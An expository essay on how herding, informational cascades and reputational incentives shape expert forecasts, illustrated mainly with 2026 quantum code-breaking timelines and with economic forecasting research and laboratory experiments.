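# Fashion cycles in expert opinion and how to detect them in technology forecasts

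## When agreement among experts is evidence

A fashion cycle in expert opinion is a rise and fall in the popularity of a view, driven by that popularity rather than by evidence. Economists have long looked for related behaviour among financial analysts and economic forecasters, whose errors show within months. Forecasts of new technologies are harder to judge because decades may pass before anyone learns who was right. Meanwhile, governments, companies and researchers act on what most experts seem to think, so it matters whether agreement among experts reflects the technology or mostly what they have read of one another's work.

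Forecasts of quantum code-breaking in 2026 show the difficulty. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption that protects banking, email and software updates. Until recently many people assumed that such a machine would exist by 2035, according to APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), an article on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Then, within one week that spring, two groups published lower estimates of the machine an attacker would need. A Google team found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, a widely used kind, with fewer resources, and a group from Caltech and the company Oratomic found a way to correct a quantum computer's errors with fewer resources. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google gave 2029 as their deadline for replacing the old encryption.

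Others soon changed their views too. Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, announced in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that he had changed his mind within a few months. At the end of April the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (2026) that reputable hardware specialists were now telling him "around 2029". In June Andreas Ahlgren of the consultancy Sopra Steria argued in Digi.no's *Tidslinjen for kvantetrusselen kollapser* (2026) that the technology giants had moved to 2029 independently of one another. In December Membrey wrote in *AI and encryption* (2026) that "every estimate is moving the same way".

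When ten experts shorten their forecasts, how much an outsider should infer depends on how the experts reached their views, but their announcements may look the same in every case. If the evidence behind one such shift should double the odds of a machine arriving early, and each expert found separate evidence of that strength, the outsider should double the odds ten times, which multiplies them by about a thousand. If all ten read the same paper, the odds should double once, and perhaps rise a little more because ten competent readers failed to find a mistake in it. If one expert read the paper and nine copied her, the odds should only double, because the other nine did not check the paper. If the expert they copied had no new evidence, the odds should not change.

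The quantum case looks like a mixture. Valsorda says he does not know what all the physics in the new papers means and relies on people who do, among them Adkins, Schmieg and Aaronson. Aaronson in turn trusts the hardware specialists' judgement above his own and adds that he is "not a timing guy". Several public warnings are therefore based on a smaller number of judgements about hardware. Neither man was wrong to defer. Valsorda needs to know whether he can rule out a code-breaking machine by 2030, because his users' security depends on the answer, and deferring to specialists is sensible for that purpose. But an outsider would be wrong to count his post as one more independent judgement. Ahlgren's argument depends mostly on the word "independently", and a shared date is not evidence of independence.

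On 1 April Aaronson guessed that the two papers together might save "maybe a year", yet the date in circulation moved six years, from 2035 to 2029. The comparison is rough, since 2035 was an assumption about when the machine would exist, while Google's 2029 is a deadline for finishing a migration, which should leave a safety margin. Hardware had also improved. In December 2025, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson had already attributed his growing confidence to that year's laboratory results. Good evidence may therefore support the other five years of the shift, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

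### The terms

Here, a forecast is a statement of when a defined event will happen or how likely it is to happen by a given time. The consensus is the mean or median of a group's forecasts on one question, so a group can have a consensus even when its members disagree widely. A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same event.

Expert consensus can shift even if no expert revises a forecast. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute has published an annual survey of quantum specialists. Its central question is how likely it is that someone will build, within ten years, a machine that can factor a 2048-bit key for RSA, a common encryption scheme, in under 24 hours. Respondents choose among ranges of probability, and the report averages the lower and upper ends separately. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* gave averages of about 19% and 34%. Their *Quantum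 Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave 28% and 49%.

Some of that rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The ten-year window ended in 2034 for the 2024 survey and in 2035 for the 2025 survey. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, points out that the panel also shrank, from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. In the 2024 survey, 15 of the 32 had put the ten-year chance at 5% or less. If six of those 15 had dropped out the next year and everyone else had repeated their answers, the upper average would have risen from 34% to about 41%. Even that extreme assumption explains only about half of the rise, so some of the experts very probably did revise their estimates.

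Independent evidence is information that one expert's forecast uses and the other forecasts being counted do not, so how much a forecast adds depends on which others have been counted. Aaronson's forecast of 2029 is informative to someone who has heard from no hardware specialist, but adds very little for someone who has already counted the people who informed him. The survey panel has a milder form of the same problem. Ivezic notes that the respondents pointed to the same recent advances, including a paper by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher and Craig Gidney's estimate of May 2025, which itself built on their algorithm. Gidney's estimate cut the size of the machine needed to break RSA from 20 million quantum bits to under a million. AI forecasts can overlap in the same way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that two of them had shortened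 their forecasts by similar amounts, partly because of the same set of measurements.

Forecasters herd when they report a forecast closer to the consensus than their evidence warrants, and anti-herd when they report one further from it than their evidence warrants. Suppose the consensus is 2030, but an engineer's tests and what she can fairly infer from her colleagues' forecasts together point to 2040. She herds if she reports 2033 and anti-herds if she reports 2050 to stand out. Moving part of the way towards better-informed colleagues is neither, because their opinions are evidence too.

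A fashion cycle involves more than herding. People adopt a view because others are adopting it and later drop it because it has become common. Evidence explains neither change, though the view may still be true. If a view spreads by imitation but people abandon it because a prototype fails, only its rise was due to fashion. Support for a view can also rise and fall in the same pattern without any fashion, when good results are followed by bad ones.

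According to Ivezic, the quantum survey's panels from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later panels did. Estimates dipped in 2022 and 2023, then climbed again. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to a change of expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital tightened and some research programmes paused. If research did slow, the machine would arrive later, and forecasters were right to lower their estimates. Calling the dip a fashion would require evidence that estimates fell further than the slowdown warranted, and that experts left the optimistic view because too many others held it.

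### What averaging removes and what it leaves

People usually defend consensus by saying that individual mistakes cancel, which is true if the mistakes differ from one forecaster to the next. Suppose a machine will arrive in 2045. One expert is too pessimistic about error correction, another is too optimistic about funding, and the rest of the panel make other mistakes. Some forecasts are too early and others too late, so the average of many is close to 2045.

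Now suppose that all the experts also took a key number from the same paper, and that this number shifts every forecast eight years too early. Each forecast contains that error on top of the expert's own. The average of a thousand forecasts is then near 2037 instead of 2045. Adding more experts makes the average steadier but doesn't reduce the eight-year error.

Economic forecasting has enough data to measure how much error is of this shared kind. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel that has had about 40 members in recent decades. They drew random groups of up to twenty forecasters, averaged each group's forecasts, and compared the mean squared error with that of a single forecaster. Had the errors been unrelated and free of bias, a group of twenty would have cut the figure to 5%. It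 levelled off at roughly 80% for economic growth and 60% for inflation, and the first five to ten people supplied most of the gain. The eleventh economist adds little because she tends to be wrong in the same quarters, and in the same direction, as the ten before her. (The same reasoning leads to a formula for the effective number of opinions, the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones.)

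*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) supports the same conclusion, although it is not fully independent evidence because it draws on the same survey. Across more than ten thousand forecasting contests, individual judgements were not distributed symmetrically around the true value. The crowd's forecasts were still useful, with an average error of around 20%, compared with 31% for a standard statistical method.

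Experts who agree may all be underestimating progress rather than overestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (who have the best records on geopolitical questions) had all expected slower progress, so averaging across the groups would also have produced an underestimate.

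### When the average itself fails

Even when experts' errors are independent, their average can be wrong if some of the errors are large enough. The review *Forecasting* (2020) gives the standard view that a simple average is a surprisingly robust way to combine point forecasts, which are forecasts of a single number. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on expert judgement, disputes this for expert panels.

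Cooke's argument in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) depends on the tails of a distribution, meaning how often extreme values occur. To demonstrate, he draws 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average, which soon settles. He then inverts every number, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, and computes the running average again. This time it never settles, because every so often a number is large enough to shift the whole average. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

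Cooke then examined about 10,000 forecasts by 698 real experts on 40 panels, all of quantities whose true values later became known. Their percentage errors behaved like the inverted numbers. In one case, the average of a panel's forecasts missed by eight orders of magnitude. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) concludes that analysts should not aggregate experts' point forecasts at all. In his data, the aggregate got worse with more experts and with more diverse ones.

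Combining experts' probability distributions can produce much smaller errors than averaging their central estimates. In a comparison of 49 panels, averaging the central estimates produced a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. Combining the full distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2 times. With equal weights, one expert in ten with an extreme estimate contributes only a tenth of the combined probability, far out in the tail, so the median barely moves.

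In technology forecasts, Cooke's objection applies to mean dates but barely affects the quantum survey's 28% to 49%. His panels estimated quantities like the volume of a volcanic eruption, which can range over many orders of magnitude, and percentage error gives very heavy weight to misses on small quantities. His panels were also too small for him to examine their tails one by one, so he pooled them. Dates vary less, but a few answers of "2300" can still shift a mean date a long way, and one answer of "never" leaves it undefined. Such answers have much less effect on a median date or an average of probabilities. In a panel of 26, no single answer can move the average probability by more than about four percentage points. Shared errors can distort all of these measures.

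A consensus can also mislead when experts split into camps. Bordley, commenting on Cooke's paper, notes that a proper combination of fat-tailed forecasts can have several peaks. If half a panel expects a machine around 2030 and the other half around 2060, a consensus of 2045 may be a date that nobody finds likely.

Cooke's 2025 paper notes that experts on a panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. Where the truth fell within one expert's stated range was moderately correlated with where it fell within another's (0.39 on average). Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. High agreement about the range of uncertainty went with greater accuracy on panels that were accurate overall, but with lower accuracy on inaccurate panels. Agreement is therefore informative mainly to someone who already has reason to trust the panel, and the obvious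 reason would be its track record.

### Why new technologies are a hard case

For most transformative technologies, there is hardly any record of how expert forecasts compared with outcomes. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and its forecasts have been tested against economic results every quarter since. The quantum survey began in 2019, so its first ten-year forecasts can't be checked until 2029. Even then, the check will reveal little about the experts' accuracy, because the whole series concerns a single event. In 2024, the upper average for a code-breaking machine within five years was about 14%. If none exists by the end of 2029, an expert who said 14% and an expert who said 1% can both claim to have been right.

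Cooke's panels make up for the shortage of feedback by asking experts an average of 14 test questions from their own fields, whose answers are known or soon will be. Technology surveys could do the same, though skill at predicting next year's error rates may not carry over to forecasting a machine fifteen years away. Slow feedback also lets bad habits persist, because an expert who has followed the crowd for a decade may have a record no different from that of one who hasn't.

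A forecast date can move because the event being forecast has changed. Shaw argues in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface Executive Summary* that the long-standing focus on 2048-bit RSA now looks misguided, because 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption will fall much earlier. The survey asks about RSA, but Google's spring 2026 paper concerned elliptic curves, which need roughly half as many physical qubits to break. Someone whose date moved from 2035 to 2029 may have changed her mind, started answering a different question, or both. The problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) found that one prominent forecast had no definition at all.

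Financial interests can also bias expert forecasts. Quantum startups raised an estimated $12.6 billion in 2025, according to Allianz's *Cracking finance*. Mosca and Piani declare that their company sells protection against the threat whose date they survey, and Membrey's employer builds post-quantum encryption into its service. Others may gain from later dates. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from a16z crypto, which invests in the blockchains that would have to migrate, calls the timelines "frequently overstated". Experts can also face pressure on their careers. After Aaronson criticised the quantum company IonQ, a self-described shareholder promised to post about him every day until his university fired him. None of this shows that anyone's forecast is wrong. But if most of a panel stands to gain from the same answer, the resulting bias is another shared error, and a larger panel of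 similar people will not average it out.

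## Why experts follow one another

Experts can converge on an answer even when they have no financial stake in it, for three main reasons. An expert may treat her colleagues' choices as evidence and change her mind. She may keep her own opinion but report something closer to the consensus so that employers and clients keep thinking she is competent. Or she may say what her colleagues want to hear because they punish dissent, for instance by refusing to work with her.

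If an expert has learned from her colleagues, she believes what she says in public and would give the same answer in an anonymous survey. If she is protecting her reputation or giving in to pressure, she may say one thing and still believe another, so an anonymous survey should get a different answer. Concern for reputation is harder to distinguish from social pressure. An expert who worries about her reputation wants people to think she has good judgement, so she can risk dissenting once she has proved her ability in some other way. Social pressure is directed at the view itself, so a good record does little to protect her from colleagues who think the view is disloyal or dangerous.

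In practice, these mechanisms mix. Kuran and Sunstein, who studied how beliefs about risks spread through public debate, describe people who partly learn from what others appear to believe and partly misstate their own views to stay socially acceptable. The two mechanisms together can be worse than either alone. If one engineer endorses a date to avoid conflict and a second thinks the endorsement is sincere, the second changes her real forecast to reflect an opinion the first didn't hold.

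### Learning from other people's choices

An informational cascade is a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores private information and copies earlier choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how one can start among sensible people who place no value on conformity. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Before anyone looks into it, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees, and knows what earlier people chose but not what their evidence was.

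Suppose research directors are deciding whether to back a new battery chemistry, and each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first four people Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan.

Ann has only her own test, so she backs the chemistry if the result is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Everyone can infer her result from her choice.

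Bob has his own result and Ann's. If both are favourable, he backs the chemistry. If Ann backed it and his own result is unfavourable, the two cancel exactly and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose Carol sees that both have backed the chemistry. She knows that Ann's test was favourable and that Bob's probably was, though he may have tossed a coin after an unfavourable one. If the chemistry is sound, the chance of two favourable tests is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance of a favourable test for Ann, an unfavourable one for Bob and a coin that lands on "back it" is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105. The chance of two backers is therefore 0.595. If the chemistry is unsound, it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. Seeing two backers should multiply Carol's odds by 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05. Her own unfavourable test would divide them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. That leaves odds of 1.31 to 1 in favour, a probability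 of 57%, so she backs the chemistry whatever her own test shows.

Dan can work all this out, so he learns nothing from Carol's choice. He faces the same odds as she did and makes the same decision, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the chemistry, everyone after them would have rejected it too. If they had disagreed, Carol would have known that their results conflicted. She would then have had only her own test to go on, as Ann did, and Dan would have been in Bob's position.

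The chance of a mistaken cascade follows from the same numbers. Suppose the chemistry is sound. After Ann and Bob decide, a correct cascade has begun with probability 0.595 and a mistaken one (two rejections) with probability 0.195. The remaining 0.21 is the chance that they split, after which the next pair faces the same probabilities. The share of cascades that end up wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. For a test of accuracy *p*, this share is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Cascades also start quickly, since the chance that ten people decide without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

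A thousand directors who act in this way are right 75% of the time, hardly better than one director who trusts her own test. If they pooled their results, the majority would almost never be wrong. In a cascade in favour of the chemistry, all of them back it, but a director whose own test was favourable is 88% confident, while one whose test was unfavourable is only 57% confident. Surveying the directors for probabilities would reveal these two groups, which would be missed by asking only whether they backed the chemistry.

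### Why a long cascade can be easy to overturn

After the first two backers, further backers add no evidence. Suppose that an independent laboratory then publishes an unfavourable result from a test that is also right 70% of the time. The odds in favour fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next director will now back the chemistry if her own test is favourable and reject it if her test is unfavourable, because an unfavourable result would lower the odds to 0.56. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the cascade has ended, however many people had joined it. A published test that was right only 57% of the time would also have ended it.

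A public signal gets people learning again, though it does not guarantee that they will reach the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens over 1,000 decisions when each private signal is right 75% of the time. Without public signals, the group ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand decisions raises that to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

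If experts agree because they fear punishment or like to conform, small news should have little effect on the consensus, which should become sturdier as more people join. This could help an outsider distinguish such a consensus from a cascade. If most of a field held a view for a decade and dropped it after one modest result, that looks more like a cascade than enforced agreement, provided the result really was modest.

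That is seldom easy to judge from history. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 farmers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None grew it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The paper presents this as a possible case of a mistaken cascade that later corrected itself, but the farmers may simply have learned about the yield before the taste. Either way, it was not a fashion cycle, since they gave up the corn because of its taste.

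The model depends on people seeing a crude choice, such as backing or rejecting, from which they can't recover the evidence behind it. If Carol had to announce a probability, it would be 57% or 88% depending on her test result, so Dan could work out the result. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. Cascades are therefore a more natural explanation for decisions to enter a field, fund it or adopt a deadline than for carefully stated probabilities. Showing people the evidence itself can also correct a mistaken cascade, since a long enough run of contrary results will change their minds even if nobody has acted on those results yet.

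### Deferring can be right for each expert and bad for the average

Most experts would make worse forecasts if they ignored one another. Suppose that a hardware specialist's forecast of a technology's arrival date has a typical error (a standard deviation) of four years, that nine colleagues outside her speciality have typical errors of eight years, and that all these errors are independent. Each colleague who hears the specialist's date should give it 80% of the weight and their own date 20%, which reduces the colleague's typical error from eight years to about 3.6.

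But the average of the ten forecasts gets worse. If all ten experts had reported their own estimates, the average would typically have been off by about 2.4 years. After the nine defer, it is typically off by about 3.3 years, because every forecast now includes much of the specialist's error. None of the nine has herded, since each reports exactly what her evidence warrants. Like Valsorda with the quantum forecasts, they are right to defer for their own purposes, but someone who plans to average their forecasts would do better with their original estimates.

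Who speaks first matters as well. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case in which the first person is slightly better informed than everyone else. If Ann goes first and her test is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, Bob should follow her even when his own result contradicts hers, so every later choice depends on her test alone. If her test is right only 69% of the time, Bob should go by his own result, and Carol then has two results to learn from. Everyone from Carol onwards is therefore better off when Ann is slightly less accurate. The best order for the group would run from least to best informed, but the authors doubt that it would arise on its own. The best-informed person usually has the least reason to wait. A committee could impose this order by asking its most senior specialist to speak last.

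### Protecting a reputation

An expert may also copy a forecast without learning anything from it. In the model in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who care how the labour market rates their ability may mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This is rational for the managers' careers but inefficient for society.

The argument depends on observers treating agreement as evidence of ability. The model's main assumption, as summarized in Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that smart people observe "a piece of the same truth", while the others observe unrelated noise. Smart people can still be wrong, because some events are unpredictable, but they tend to be wrong together. When two managers make the same mistake, an employer can attribute it to bad luck that would have misled any competent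 person. The employer has much less reason to excuse a manager who made the mistake alone.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each of two forecasters has an even chance of being skilled, and that nobody, including the forecasters, knows who is. All skilled forecasters see the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and each unskilled one sees the equivalent of her own coin toss. The first forecaster reports her signal. If the employer assumes that the second also reports honestly, then once the outcome is known he will put the chance that she is skilled at:

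| | Second forecaster proves right | Second forecaster proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the first | 64% | 53% |
| She disagreed with the first | 47% | 20% |

A forecaster's reputation suffers much less if she is wrong along with others than if she is wrong alone. With these numbers, being wrong with others even leaves her with a better reputation than being right alone, though that would change if skilled forecasters' signals were much more reliable. She therefore has a motive to agree with the others regardless of her own signal.

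An employer who understands this will learn nothing from her agreement and will go on giving her a 50% chance of being skilled. But 50% is still better than 47% or 20%. As long as he would take a dissenting forecast as honest, she does best to copy, even if she has some further reason to believe that the first forecaster is wrong. (Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding does not require skilled people's signals to be correlated.)

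Long-range forecasts make the problem worse because an employer may have to judge an expert decades before the outcome is known. In the same example, the employer could compare the two reports only with each other. If she assumed both were honest, she would put the second forecaster's chance of being skilled at 60% if the reports agreed and 33% if they disagreed. Disagreeing would therefore hurt the forecaster's reputation immediately, and even if the forecast was right, the forecaster might retire before the outcome showed it.

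### Fads among academics

Sunstein (2001), in *On Academic Fads and Fashions*, applies both mechanisms to his own profession, academic law. He asks why critical legal studies, a movement that treated law as a form of politics, disappeared. He also asks why law professors came to respect textualism and originalism, which interpret laws by their wording or original meaning, two decades after ridiculing them. Sunstein thinks it far too optimistic to say that ideas survive on their merits, though he grants that this is partly true because academics are generally committed to truth.

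He explains that academics take information from what their colleagues do and say, and feel pressure from what they think their colleagues believe. By responding, they strengthen both influences on everyone else. When a young scholar picks a topic because it is popular, it looks a little more popular to the next scholar, who can't tell whether the first one chose it for its merits. Doctors are open to the same influence. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of surgical fads that rose and fell among physicians who relied on what their colleagues were doing.

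Sunstein thinks the forces that produce error and confusion in fads can also spark creativity and give new ideas a chance to prosper. This might happen with a new technology, which starts with few supporters and little data. If every researcher waited for good evidence before joining, nobody would produce any. A fad that brings fifty laboratories to a neglected approach may show within a few years whether it works, but the laboratories have to run their own tests and publish the failures. If they mainly repeat one another's hopes, they will use up the money without finding out.

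### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate learning from the other two mechanisms by paying people only for their own accuracy. In the best-known design, which Anderson and Holt published in 1997, six participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times in three, and then announced a guess in turn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws should have produced one, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

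Later experiments suggested that people learn from others less well than earlier ones had indicated. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments of this type. The data covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to economist Robin Hanson's *The Wisdom Of Others*. Weizsäcker used the record of choices and outcomes to estimate when a participant would have done better to follow others than to trust her own signal. In those situations, most participants chose wrongly. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although they should have done so at anything above even odds.

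Part of that gap came from Weizsäcker's method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that he had used the data to estimate how accurate the signals were, even though the participants knew the true accuracy. Chance variation in those estimates can make sensible people look stubborn. They simulated players who nearly always responded well to the evidence. When following others was the better choice, these players did so 88% of the time by a measure that used the true accuracy, but only 61% by Weizsäcker's.

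They then repeated the analysis with the true figures on 30,683 decisions, about 95% of which were also in Weizsäcker's data. When following others was the better choice, participants did it 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. They switched to following others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Their mistakes lost them fairly little money, since they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned. People therefore lean towards their own evidence, but by less than the 2010 paper suggested.

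This bias benefits everyone who comes later. A person who sticks to her own signal when she should follow the crowd is less likely to be right, but her choice reveals something about her evidence. Hanson suggests that one reason people outside the laboratory might stick to their own signals is that copying makes them look unsure of their own analysis.

The experiments in these collections mostly gave participants signals of similar quality, but real experts differ in how much they know. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) varied signal quality in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*. Seven participants received signals that were right two times in three and made public guesses in turn. Others watched those guesses and then guessed privately, using signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

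The participants with the best signals followed the crowd too much. A run of identical public guesses never contained more information than two of the public players' signals, which together give odds of about 4 to 1. One strong signal gives odds of 6 to 1, so its holder should always have ignored the crowd. But when guesses that contradicted the strong signal outnumbered the others by four or more, its average holder followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen the other guesses. Those with the weakest signals trusted their own signals too much. If specialists behave the same way, those whose dissent would be most useful may give it up when they are outnumbered.

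One likely cause is that people count copied opinions as fresh evidence. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker asked participants to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far, including their own. Each participant could see all the earlier estimates, so the correct method was to add their own signal to the latest one. About 75% did so. The other 25% failed to allow for the overlap between the earlier estimates, which led to too much imitation, though the losses were mild. According to March and Ziegelmeyer, this neglect was strong in a harder version, in which several people moved at once and participants had to correct for information their predecessors shared to get the right answer.

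Professionals make similar errors. The 2021 review cites a field experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

These results suggest that real cascades may be less fragile than the model implies. In the model, the thousandth supporter of a view adds no evidence, so modest news can overturn the view. If many people treat that supporter as further evidence, a popular view will become harder to dislodge as it spreads, even if nobody feels pressure to conform. A field that keeps its consensus after bad news may be punishing dissent, or its members may have counted the same few pieces of evidence many times.

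## Why experts leave a popular view, and how this can produce cycles

Learning, reputation and social pressure can all lead experts to agree, but a fashion cycle also requires some of them to leave a view because it has become common, so they must gain something by differing. A forecaster may get more credit for being right when few others are, or may want to look like a different kind of thinker from the people who hold the common view, but neither motive produces a cycle by itself.

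### Looking well informed and winning a contest

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare two ways of rewarding forecasters and find that the two distort forecasts in opposite directions. In their model, each forecaster starts from the same public estimate, called the prior, and also has some private evidence. They all report at the same time, so none can copy another.

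Suppose the public estimate is that a new machine will arrive in 2040, and an engineer's private evidence alone suggests 2030. If the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2035. In general, an honest forecaster gives her evidence a weight of *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*), where *τ* is the precision of the evidence (one divided by its variance) and *ν* is the precision of the prior, which here is the public estimate.

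Now suppose her clients want to know how good her private evidence is, and they assume that she reports honestly. If she reports 2035, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 2030, and they will later compare 2030 with the date the machine arrives. She expects that date to be 2035, so she expects her evidence to look five years off. To make them infer that her evidence pointed to 2035, she can report 2037.5 instead, which is herding toward what everyone already believed.

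A prize for the closest forecast has the opposite effect. The engineer thinks 2035 is the most likely date, so moving slightly away from it barely reduces her chance of being right. But fewer rivals choose dates further from 2040, so she would share the prize with fewer people if she won with one of them. If all her rivals were honest, her best forecast would be 2030, the date she would give if she ignored the public estimate. When everyone reasons like this, the rivals' forecasts spread out too, and differing gains her less. The forecasters settle on a weight of (√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*)/2*ν*, which is about 0.62 here.

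| What the engineer is rewarded for | Weight on her private evidence | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A small error | 0.50 | 2035 |
| Evidence that looks good, if clients take her at face value | 0.25 | 2037.5 |
| Being closest, in a large contest | 0.62 | 2033.8 |

Clients who understand the herding motive won't believe her forecast as stated. But if they corrected for her caution, they could again infer 2030 from her forecast of 2037.5, and she would have a reason to move it even closer to 2040. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable arrangement lets her convey everything she knows. Clients can still believe her about whether her evidence points earlier or later than 2040. If the prior and her evidence each have a typical error of ten years, clients can treat "earlier" as a forecast of about 2034 and "later" as one of about 2046. These forecasts are no longer pulled towards the prior,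 but they are cruder, with a typical error of 8.3 years compared with 7.1 for honest ones.

The contest can make the consensus more accurate even though it makes each forecast less accurate. Suppose the machine will arrive in 2030 and a thousand engineers have independent private evidence. Their honest forecasts would average close to 2035, because each engineer gives half the weight to the same mistaken public estimate. Their contest forecasts would average close to 2033.8. Someone who knew how much the engineers exaggerated could also work out their evidence from their forecasts, which is impossible when they report only "earlier" or "later".

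The result about caution assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate, because better evidence justifies moving further from the prior, so a bold forecast makes them look skilled. This may be why older forecasters deviated more from the consensus in a study by Lamont that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite. Clients could remove the distortion by committing in advance to judge forecasters only on the size of their errors, since forecasters would then do best by reporting what they actually expect.

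Most forecasters probably face a mix of these rewards. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two and finds that forecasters are too cautious or too bold depending on which reward is stronger. They report honestly only if the two balance exactly.

### Disagreement without different beliefs

Forecasters may have a reason to make different forecasts even if they all believe the same thing. In the model from Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, all forecasters have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Their pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity their employers get when a forecast is right. If several forecasters are right, their employers share the publicity.

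In the extreme case where forecasters care only about publicity, a survey could show them disagreeing even though they all hold the same beliefs. Suppose 100 forecasters think a technology has a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 30% chance of arriving in the 2040s and a 20% chance of arriving in the 2050s, and that those who name the right decade share the publicity equally. If all of them said "2030s", each would have a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. One who switched to "2040s" would have a 30% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters would keep switching until 50 said "2030s", 30 said "2040s" and 20 said "2050s", when nobody could gain by switching again.

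If employers value accuracy as well as publicity, forecasts gather closer to the consensus, and those furthest from it come from forecasters whose employers care most about publicity. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. The newsletter honours its most accurate forecaster each year. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, tended to be furthest from the consensus, while banks and industrial companies tended to be closest. Firms that wanted only accuracy would have had little reason to depart from the consensus, since only one of the 38 firms with long enough records beat it over the whole period.

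The paper acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Independent forecasters may use more unusual methods than banks do, or they may be overconfident. An experiment can rule out such differences by randomly assigning people to rewards, as Mugerman, Winter and Yafeh (2025) did in *The Grant Proposal Game*.

In one example, three researchers apply for grants without knowing whether the funder prefers theoretical or empirical work. Each preference is equally likely, and proposals of the preferred kind get priority. If there are two grants and all three propose theory, each has a two-thirds chance of winning. A researcher who switched to empirical work would have only a one-half chance, so it is better to stay with the others. If there is only one grant, staying gives a one-third chance and switching still gives one half, so it is better to switch.

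In the experiment, 171 people in groups of 21 to 25 spent thirty rounds guessing which of two names would win a bet. After each round they saw how everyone had guessed. In half of the groups the top 80% of guessers won points, and in the other half only the top 20% did, though they won more. In the last ten rounds, people followed the previous round's majority 66% of the time in the groups where most could win and 53% of the time in the groups where few could.

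As predicted, rewarding people for being different reduced conformity, but both groups' results were far from the theoretical values. When most people could win, they should all have ended up making the same guess, but the average majority over the thirty rounds was only 66%. When only a few could win, people should have split almost evenly, but the average majority was 61%, slightly larger than the 58% that coin tosses would produce in a group of 25.

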